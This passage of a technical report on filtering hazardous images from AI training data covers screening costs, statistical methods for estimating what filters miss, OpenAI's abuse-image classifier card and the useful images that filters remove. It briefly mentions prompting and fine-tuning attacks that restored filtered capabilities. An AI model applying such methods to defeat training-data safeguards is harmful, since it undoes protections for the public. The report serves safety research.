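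Finding the cuts between shots also takes time, since a program such as TransNetV2 looks at every frame. In *VidaForge*'s tests, TransNetV2 took 78 seconds to process 1,000 videos on eight H200 chips, and PySceneDetect took 61 seconds on 64 processor cores. If those videos were about 29 seconds long, the average in the dataset, a million hours of video would take about 21,000 H200-hours with TransNetV2 or about 134,000 core-hours with PySceneDetect. A core costs far less to rent than an H200. A developer who doesn't need the cuts for training could avoid this step by dividing every video into one-minute pieces.

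### Storage and human review

A million hours of video at 5 megabits per second, a typical rate for high-definition streaming, takes up about 2.25 petabytes. Downloading it over a 10-gigabit connection would take three weeks. Storing it would cost $45,000 a month at $20 per terabyte, roughly what cloud companies charge. Five months of storage would cost twice as much as running the small guard once.

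Most of that isn't an extra cost of filtering, because the developer needs the videos for training anyway. The filter's own results take up little space. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a billion of them fit in 1.5 terabytes and cost about $30 a month to store. Saving all 3.6 billion frames sampled from a million hours as separate pictures would take 360 terabytes, at 100 kilobytes each.

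Human review can cost more than all the computing. Suppose a filter flags one image in 10,000 from a corpus of a billion, and a specialist who earns $100 an hour spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing the 100,000 flagged images would take 833 hours and cost $83,000, more than five times the cost of the cascade in the example. If the filter flagged 1% of the corpus, the review would cost $8.3 million and take one person more than 40 years. Developers therefore have to let the filter remove most flagged images automatically and pay people to check a sample.

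### Reusing work the pipeline already does

If a developer already has embeddings, adding a hazard classifier costs almost nothing. The nudity classifier in NVIDIA's toolkit has around 5 million parameters, judging by its file size. It would use about 10 million operations per image, less than a ten-thousandth of the number needed to compute the CLIP embedding. An A100 could do the arithmetic for a billion images in about two minutes, though reading the stored embeddings would take longer.

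For Cosmos, NVIDIA computed video embeddings once and used them to find clips with too much overlaid text, sort clips by type, remove duplicates and search the collection. A hazard classifier could have used the same embeddings. Computing the embeddings was a modest expense because embedding models usually have a few hundred million parameters, while captioning models can have several billion. *Training Video Foundation Models with NVIDIA NeMo* gives captioning as an example of the stage that limits a pipeline's speed. A developer who already pays for captions could run a text filter on them at little extra cost.

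Developers can also lower the cost by screening video after they have cut it down for training. NVIDIA reduced its 20 million hours to about 100 million pretraining clips, none longer than a minute, so the clips contain at most 1.7 million hours. Running the 0.5B guard on those clips instead of the original footage would cut the screening cost from $2.2 million to less than $190,000. However, the developer would have to screen the discarded footage separately before using it for anything else.

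*VidaForge* saves each clip's scores separately from the decision to keep or reject it. If a hazard filter did the same, the developer could change a threshold without running the model again. A new policy would still require running the guard model again, but not recomputing the embeddings.

### Are prices falling?

Chip rental prices have fallen over the long run but rose in early 2026. The H100 price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand capacity had sold out, so some developers couldn't rent extra chips at any listed price.

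Better software can reduce screening costs more than a lower GPU rental price can. With standard code, NVIDIA's captioner processed 0.21 clips per second on an H100. Using a faster program to run the model, processing clips in batches of 16, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised this to 1.96 clips per second, which cut the cost per clip by about 89%. LlavaGuard may have similar room to improve on its published speed.

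Newer systems can also run larger models in the same chip time. In *VidaForge*'s tests, a 27-billion-parameter model captioned 10,000 clips in 642 seconds on eight H200s, or about 0.51 chip-seconds per clip. NVIDIA's 13-billion-parameter captioner had taken the same chip time per clip on an H100. The comparison is rough because the clips and settings differed and the H200 has faster memory. Even so, a developer may be able to screen the next corpus with a more capable guard on the same budget.

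## How can anyone tell what the filter misses?

A developer can estimate precision by checking a sample of what the filter removed. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed hazards are scattered among everything the filter kept. To estimate their number, a developer must either pay for millions of expert labels or make assumptions about what the missed images look like.

### Why most flags are false alarms

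Precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, so precision is very low when hazards are rare.

If a corpus of a billion images contains 1,000 hazardous ones, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about ten million other images. Roughly one flag in 11,000 will be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below one in a million.

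A training filter can still be worth running at that precision, because it removes only 1% of the corpus. But if specialists spent 30 seconds on each flagged image, the review would take 83,000 hours, or about 93 hours for every hazardous image found.

### What a random check can prove

To calculate recall, a developer needs to know how many hazards the filter caught and how many it missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on searching large document collections, estimates both numbers from samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents. It warns that the recall estimate can be seriously biased when relevant documents are very rare and the samples are small.

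With rare hazards, the likeliest result of checking a random sample of unflagged images is that none is hazardous. If the true rate of hazards among those images is p, the chance of drawing n images and finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no hazards in a sample of 3,000 images that passed the filter, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such images is a hazard. A corpus of a billion images could still contain about a million missed hazards. The table assumes that the filter caught 900 hazards and that labeling an image takes 30 seconds.

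| Images labelled, none hazardous | Hazards that could remain | Lowest recall this allows | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 300,000 | 10,000 | 8% | 2,500 |
| 3 million | 1,000 | 47% | 25,000 |
| 30 million | 100 | 90% | 250,000 |

At $100 an hour, the work in the bottom row would cost $25 million, while the example cascade in the previous section screened the whole corpus for $16,000.

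Even a good filter could fail this test. If only 20 hazards remained, a sample of 30 million would have a 45% chance of containing at least one, and finding one would mean the developer could no longer claim that fewer than 100 were left. The calculation also assumes that specialists recognise every hazard they see, but they can't when the image doesn't show enough to decide.

### Sampling by score

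Missed hazards should be more common among images that scored just below the threshold than among those that scored close to zero. A developer can therefore label a larger share of the images near the threshold, then correct for this oversampling when estimating how many hazards the filter missed.

In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the unflagged images into bins by score and labels a random sample from each. If bin k holds Nₖ images, and hₖ of the nₖ labelled ones are hazardous, the estimated number of missed hazards is:

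M = Σₖ Nₖ hₖ / nₖ

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for platforms that have to report how much rule-breaking content they miss. People still decide every label, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) applies the method to finding paragraphs about wages in notes of a central bank's conversations with firms. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bins gave a recall estimate with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

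Importance sampling does without bins. The program draws image x with probability q(x), which rises with its score, and divides each hazard it finds by that probability. After n draws, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a hazardous image and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ / q(xᵢ)

Every potentially hazardous image must have some chance of being selected. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) notes that importance sampling is generally considered more effective than stratified sampling at reducing random error. In one comparison in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), drawing items in proportion to the square root of their score gave a smaller error with 100 labels than stratified sampling did with 300.

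The best choice of q depends on the quantity the developer is trying to estimate, so in practice the developer has to choose q using the classifier's scores. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) cautions that these scores are often poorly calibrated for rare categories.

Both methods save labels only if the missed hazards have fairly high scores. Suppose the lowest bin contains 50 photographs of stove-top kettles and 900 million other images, and specialists label 10,000 images from it. They have about one chance in 1,800 of seeing a kettle. If they see none, the estimate for the bin is zero, and if they see one, it is 90,000. The estimate is unbiased because it would average 50 over many repeated checks, but a developer runs the check once and will almost certainly get zero. With no kettles found, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 270,000 for the bin.

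A developer can reduce this problem by ranking the images with a different model from the one that filtered them. A large VLM might give stove-top kettles a high score even though the filter didn't. Running the VLM on a billion images is expensive, but it could rank a random sample of a few million.

### Planting known hazards

The developer can also add images that specialists have confirmed as hazardous, run the filter, and count how many of them it flags. If it flags 270 of 300, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. This method takes by far the least work because nobody has to search the corpus.

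The test assumes that the planted images are as hard for the filter to detect as the real ones, which can't be checked without finding real ones. Images found by searching for the hazard's name tend to be clear, well-labelled examples. If all 300 show electric kettles, the test doesn't measure how well the filter detects stove-top kettles. MONET's search around known nudes had the same limitation.

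The planted images should not include images used to train the filter, or near copies of them. They also need to go through the same resizing, compression and captioning as the rest of the corpus, or the filter might detect them by their file format. Afterwards the developer must remove the ones the filter missed, so the test doesn't add hazardous images to the training data.

### Comparing two detectors

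Capture-recapture began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks. The same arithmetic works for any two searches. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two authors who each look for papers to include in a literature survey.

Suppose detector A finds 60 hazardous images, detector B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. B found half of A's images. If B is equally likely to find an image whether or not A found it, then B also found half of all the hazardous images, so there are 100. In general:

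N = n_A × n_B / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Here m is the number of images on both lists. Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different images, so they missed about 20 and their combined recall is 80%.

A corrected formula by Chapman works better with small numbers:

N = (n_A + 1)(n_B + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives about 99, with a 95% confidence interval of 84 to 115, so combined recall could be from 70% to 95%. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports a real case with similar numbers. A keyword search flagged 49 of 2,000 prediction markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The estimated total was 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. But the paper uses this figure only to diagnose how the searches fail, because both may have missed the same markets.

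The estimate can be badly wrong if both detectors miss the same kinds of image. Suppose the corpus contains 200 hazardous images. Half are posters and labelled diagrams, which produce the counts above (60, 50 and 30). The other half are photographs without text, which neither detector can recognise. The formula still gives a total of 100, so the developer would report 80% recall when the true figure is 40%.

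Partial overlap between blind spots also biases the result. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that pairs of lists used to count people in public health and demography often overlap in this way, which leads researchers to underestimate the population. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulated three searches. The second had a 60% chance of finding an item the first had found and a 50% chance of finding one the first had missed. Together the searches found 87.5% of the items, but a method that wrongly treated the first two as independent estimated 95.4%. The simulation used a million samples, so more data would not have fixed the error.

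Two image classifiers will usually miss some of the same images, since both detect clear, well-lit examples more easily than blurred ones. Bugaud found that VLMs also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. A better pair would use different evidence, such as an image classifier and a text filter that reads labels through OCR. But if the text filter mostly finds posters and the image classifier mostly finds photographs, few images will be on both lists, and the formula will overestimate the total instead of underestimating it. In the example, if only ten images were on both lists, the estimate would be 300.

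Specialists must also confirm every image that goes into the calculation, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. At one correct flag in 11,000, they would have to check about 670,000 images to confirm 60 hazards. If the developer had them check only the highest-scoring flags, the estimate would again be too low, because those are the obvious cases that both detectors are likely to find.

If the detectors flag very few of the same items, that would be a useful warning that at least one of them misses a lot, but a large overlap is weak evidence that few hazards remain.

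### How OpenAI reported on its abuse-image classifier

The best public example of how to report a filter's errors comes from child safety. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that looks for new child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how the classifier was built and tested. ROOST, which added the classifier to its own moderation software, says this was the first model card for any classifier of this kind.

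OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from NCMEC, which gave the company controlled access to material from past cases. Few developers could run such a test alone, because the law restricts holding these images.

OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline on labelled images kept out of training, so the company could calculate recall and break it down by group. It also evaluated the classifier online on images that people had uploaded, which shows how the classifier performs at a realistic base rate.

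Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images. Its flags were about twice as likely to be correct, which is another way of describing the same improvement. For example, if 10 of the old tool's 100 flags were abuse images, the new one would find about 10 with 52 flags, raising precision from 10% to 19%.

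The comparison doesn't measure how many abuse images both tools missed. Two tools can find equal numbers whether both have 95% recall or both have 40%. A developer comparing a new weapons filter with an old one would have the same problem.

Three companies also tested the classifier on their own material. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These results are not directly comparable because the first is precision at a high threshold, the second depends on the company's rules for banning users, and the third is recall for one kind of content.

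Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that in the offline evaluation the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child as one from another group. The real gap could differ if the test images aren't representative, and the tags are estimates based on US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. Rodriguez and colleagues add that other developers publish no comparable figures, so their classifiers could be better or worse.

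The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and says OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started its own research into how accurate such tools are.

### What a balanced test set hides

An average over all the test images could have concealed the gap between groups. If one image in ten were in the Black-tagged group and recall for the rest were 88%, overall recall would still be 85%. A test of a weapons filter would report recall separately for groups such as posters, photographs, hand drawings, scanned pages and video frames, and for the languages of any labels. This requires a larger test set. With 300 hazardous examples split equally among ten groups, catching 27 of the 30 in one group gives a confidence interval of 74% to 97% for that group's recall.

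Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless images, which makes precision look far better than it will be on a corpus. On 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless images, the filter from the start of this section would flag 900 of the first group and ten of the second, for a precision of 98.9%. On the billion-image corpus, the same filter's precision is 0.009%, and its F1 score falls from 0.94 to 0.0002. OpenAI explains in its card why precision on held-out images can differ so much from precision on real traffic.

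A small test set also can't measure a low false-positive rate. If a filter flags none of 1,000 harmless images, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule. At that rate, the filter would remove three million harmless images from a corpus of a billion.

The developer can measure the false-positive rate on the real corpus by running the filter on a million random images, without labelling any of them. When only one image in a million is hazardous, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of the sample that the filter flags is practically equal to its false-positive rate. A useful report would give this rate alongside recall on labelled hazards, broken down by group, at the threshold the developer intends to use.

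### Training a model with and without the filter

The developer can also measure the effect of missed images instead of counting them, by training one model on filtered data and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, then testing both for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did this for text, but no public study appears to have done it for images of technical hazards.

The nearest example, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tests whether removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data stops it from depicting them. The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. Existing detectors could not remove every picture of a child from the dataset. Even when only a small percentage of those pictures remained, some prompting methods got the filtered model to produce the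 stand-in with only a few more attempts than the unfiltered model needed. Fine-tuning on pictures of children made the stand-in even easier to produce.

Recall alone would not have shown how little protection the filter gave, so a high recall figure isn't enough to establish that a filter works. The result may not carry over to procedures, because a generator can learn children and glasses from separate pictures and combine them, whereas a procedure depends on specific facts.

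The main cost is the extra training. At Akash's price, a second model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $43,000, and a second copy of Llama 3.1 405B about $84 million, so developers will normally run this test on small models. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so tests on small models may understate the benefit of filtering. The comparison is also uninformative if the small model can't learn the procedure even from unfiltered data.

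The developer also needs a test of what models learn from hazardous images, and none appears to be public. If such a test had 1,270 questions, as WMDP-Bio does, and two models scored near 40%, a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, assuming the models' errors are independent. Two training runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models, so a careful developer would repeat each run.

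If the filtered and unfiltered models score the same, the filter may have missed the important images, the models may have learned the same facts from text, or the images may never have taught them much. To separate the effects of text and images, the developer could train four models: one with no filter, one with only the text filter, one with only the image filter, and one with both. Training all four at the scale of *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $170,000.

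A lower score in the filtered model is also ambiguous. The filter removes harmless laboratory pictures along with hazardous ones, so the score may be lower only because the model had less training on laboratories in general. As a control, researchers could train another model after removing similar but harmless pictures instead, in the same number as the filter removed. None of these comparisons would identify which hazardous images the filter missed, or how many.

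A developer could link the two kinds of measurement by experimenting with a harmless procedure, such as descaling a kettle. It would include 0%, 1%, 10% or all of a set of pictures of the procedure in the training data of otherwise identical small models, then test what each model learned. Shilov and colleagues did something similar with Spanish text. If 1% of the pictures taught a model nearly as much as all of them, even a filter with 99% recall would do little good. If a model learned almost nothing from 10%, then 90% recall might be enough, and the developer wouldn't need 30 million labels to prove that the filter's recall was higher.

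## What useful images would the filter remove?

A visual hazard filter set for high recall would mostly remove ordinary laboratory photographs, microscope images, pictures of industrial equipment and safety-training material. Hazardous and harmless pictures of the same equipment have similar embeddings. If the classifier can't tell them apart, a threshold that catches 90% of the hazardous pictures also removes about 90% of the harmless ones. The filter could remove safety posters because they show warning labels, protective clothing and numbered steps, as a hazardous instruction sheet might.

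No developer has published such losses for a weapons filter, but several have been measured for other filters.

### Losses from nudity and violence filters

The filters that OpenAI used for DALL·E 2 discarded about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. They made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

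If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of the mentions afterwards. But when OpenAI compared filtered and unfiltered versions of GLIDE, the filtered version produced almost exclusively images of men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered version produced a smaller majority of men. A modest change across the whole corpus can therefore hide a large change in one subject.

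OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. The card doesn't report how many images were restored.

Stability AI used LAION's nudity detector to filter the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset, which made good pictures of people harder to generate. A few weeks later, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a looser filter. The company fine-tuned the model on the newly filtered data and reported better anatomy and hands.

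How many images this detector removes depends heavily on the threshold. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a cautious threshold of 0.2 on LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, and kept just over 90% of the images. The default in NVIDIA's toolkit is 0.5.

The clearest error rates are for art. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media companies had censored, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images. They counted every artwork as safe. The bottom row of the table is calculated from the number of artworks that all three classifiers passed.

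| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Bumble's detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| At least one of the three | 62% | 39% | Not reported |

Bumble's detector removed the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was more permissive rather than better at recognising art. The bottom row shows the losses from discarding every image that at least one detector flags. MONET used this rule with a different set of detectors. The censored artworks are an unusually hard test, since a platform had already objected to each of them.

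Filters can also flag medical images. The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023) tested three commercial tools on a US National Cancer Institute picture of a clinical breast examination. Microsoft's gave 82% confidence that the picture was sexually explicit, Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity", and Google's gave it the highest score for raciness. The tools also rated some pictures by a photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding as racy or explicit.

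Meta's automated systems removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms even though the company's rules allowed it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, told the company to improve its detection of text printed on images. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that, over 30 days in 2023, the improved system helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. These cases show that the errors happen, but nobody appears to have published the share of medical or breastfeeding images that such filters remove from a training corpus.

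### What a quality filter removed

Filters that have nothing to do with safety can also remove some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) studied a filter for DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. The filter uses CLIP to compare each image with its caption and keeps the pairs that match best. At a similarity threshold of 0.243, it kept the top 30% of 12.8 million pairs.

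The researchers then estimated who or what each image-caption pair showed, using words in the captions, face-analysis software, language detection and website addresses. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, the software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. English captions passed the filter 48% of the time, well above the average, while captions with LGBTQ+ terms passed less often than those with other identity terms. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also tended to pass less often.

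*Who's in and who's out?* cautions that face-analysis software makes mistakes and that the differences between groups may have other causes, since some websites write better captions. Some educational material did well, and a marketplace for teachers' worksheets was among the 20 sites with the highest pass rates.

A hazard filter that relies on CLIP could have similar biases, for example by removing more laboratory pictures from some countries than from others. A hazard filter's losses also look smaller next to those from the study's quality filter, which had already discarded 70% of the data.

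### Correcting the balance

OpenAI dealt with the imbalance in DALL·E 2's data by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in training. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to predict which dataset an image came from. The weight for image x is:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats make up two-thirds of what remains. The formula gives each dog a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat, which restores the original balance.

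OpenAI used a weak classifier, a linear probe on a small CLIP model, because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories the filter affected. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values.

Reweighting would work badly when hazardous images look like harmless ones. Suppose a filter removes 87.5% of laboratory photographs, hazardous and harmless alike. To restore the balance, each remaining photograph has to count eight times as much, including the hazardous ones that the filter missed. Those hazardous photographs would together have as much weight as all the hazardous photographs had before filtering, although the model would be trained on fewer different examples. A developer should therefore increase the weight only of images that specialists or a trusted source have vetted.

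### An estimate for a weapons filter

Suppose 5% of a billion-image corpus is scientific or technical. If fₛ is the false-positive rate within science and fₒ is the rate elsewhere, the overall rate is:

f = 0.05 fₛ + 0.95 fₒ

Tests of existing guards suggest some plausible false-positive rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 had rates between 0.1% and 5.8% on harmless technical material. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on AI-generated diagrams, records and other images that could help someone cause harm, including chemical and biological harm. On 200 harmless images of the same kinds, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%.

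However, at those false-positive rates, the dedicated guards caught only 1.6% to 44% of the harmful images. The team's own method had GPT-5.4 check separately whether an image had relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the visuals supported it, and whether a harmless context applied. This caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of the 200 harmless ones, a result still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%. The harmful images in the test were also generated to serve a harmful purpose, so they were probably easier to recognise than an ambiguous photograph of a centrifuge.

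The table shows four invented filters, from narrow to very broad.

| False-positive rate outside science | False-positive rate within science | Overall rate | Science images lost | Share of all losses that are science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.06% | 500,000 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% | 3 million | 76% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% | 10 million | 91% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 45 million | 90% |

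The filter in the bottom row discards the same share of its corpus as DALL·E 2's filter did, but it removes nearly all the scientific content. A developer that reports only the overall removal rate could describe any of these filters as removing 5% or less of the corpus.

The overall removal rate for science images can hide the same problem. If a tenth of the science images are laboratory photographs, the second filter could remove 60% of those photographs while keeping every chart and telescope picture.

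### What the model would lose

Losing 6% of scientific images at random would probably make little difference, because the remaining images would teach much the same skills. It is more serious to lose most images of one kind, as Stability AI found with images of people. A model trained on few laboratory photographs might still learn from text what a centrifuge does, but be worse at recognising one or detecting that its lid is open.

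General tests can miss such a loss. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on about 8 million mostly AI-generated pictures, with and without the 1.2% that LlavaGuard rated unsafe. Standard scores for image quality and match to the prompt hardly changed, but the tests used captions of everyday scenes, which wouldn't reveal whether a model had become worse at drawing a microscope slide.

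Results from other kinds of data are fairly encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues found that even their broadest filter, which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, had almost no effect on prediction of other proteins. But protein databases label entries by organism, so they could separate what to remove from what to keep much more cleanly than an image classifier can.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from text while keeping biology, where the boundary is less clear. They varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. As the model lost more medical ability, it also lost more biology. The equivalent test for images would measure skills closest to the hazard, such as reading laboratory photographs.

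AI2D, a benchmark of school diagrams, would be a poor test of the filter's effect on a model's skills if the filter keeps nearly all such diagrams. MMMU's exam questions and SciVideoBench's videos of experiments look more suitable. A developer can choose by running the filter on each benchmark's images, because a benchmark with many flagged images tests the skills most likely to suffer. The developer should then report scores separately for each type of image, so that good results on charts don't hide poor ones on microscopy.

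### How generously to filter

OpenAI argues for removing too much because a developer can add data later but can't easily remove what a model has learned. Stable Diffusion 2.1 supports the first point, since Stability AI restored within weeks much of what users missed in version 2.0. According to The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, also told critics of version 2.0 that users could fine-tune it on the missing material themselves.

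The ease of adding data later is also a weakness of filtering, because attackers can do it too. Maiwald and colleagues' attack cost $80 and restored what their filter had removed. Adding data can also have a drawback for the developer. In one of their mid-sized models, restoring performance on viral proteins slightly worsened performance on other proteins, by more than filtering had changed it.

The argument has another weakness for technical images, because a developer who wants to add harmless laboratory photographs later still has to separate them from hazardous ones, which the filter couldn't do. Waiting helps only if better classifiers become available or specialists have time to review a smaller set of images.

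The case for narrow filtering is that scientific skill is a large part of what AI companies sell, and a model that can't read a gel or a circuit diagram is less useful to researchers. Broad filters also have diminishing returns. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the 96,000 images LlavaGuard had flagged, the share of unsafe output on their mostly adversarial prompts fell from 20.6% to 16.6%. Requiring three more classifiers to agree that an image was safe lowered the share only to 13.6% and removed another 1.16 million images, about 16 times as many per percentage point as the first step.

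The researchers also found that weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase in unsafe output, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. They recommend filtering by category.

For procedural hazards, a developer could sensibly filter posters, manual pages and labelled diagrams broadly, and photographs narrowly. A single poster can show a whole procedure, but an ambiguous photograph reveals little by itself, and removing such photographs causes much of the loss of useful images. Where the accompanying text makes a photograph hazardous, the developer can remove both.

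### Ways to keep more

Training a classifier on better harmless examples can make it more selective. O'Brien and colleagues added expert-labelled general biology documents to their training data so that their classifier would stop flagging ordinary biology. An image filter would need similar examples from ordinary laboratories. A written policy can also include exemptions, as *PolicyShiftGuard* does for anatomical charts and health education.

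Masking removes only part of an item. Rathi and Radford either replaced the flagged tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but didn't train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, this preserved more of the model's ability in biology than deleting whole documents. With images, a developer could cover one panel of a diagram or a label on a bottle, or drop one figure and keep the rest of the page. The filter would have to locate the hazardous part, and an ambiguous photograph may not have a distinct hazardous part.

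Developers could also replace the removed images with vetted ones, such as pictures licensed from a school textbook publisher. Specialists would need hundreds of hours to check even 100,000 images, far fewer than the 3 million lost in the table's second row. But carefully chosen images could cover every common instrument and technique.

A developer can also keep the hazardous knowledge in a restricted version of the model. Roland and colleagues add removable modules to a language model and train each one on a particular subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Trusted users get the model with the relevant module, and everyone else gets it without. Supporting five combinations of subjects this way cost a fifth as much as training five separate models on filtered data. Their experiments used text and code. With images, the method would make false positives less harmful, because a wrongly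 flagged laboratory photograph would still help to train the version that scientists use.
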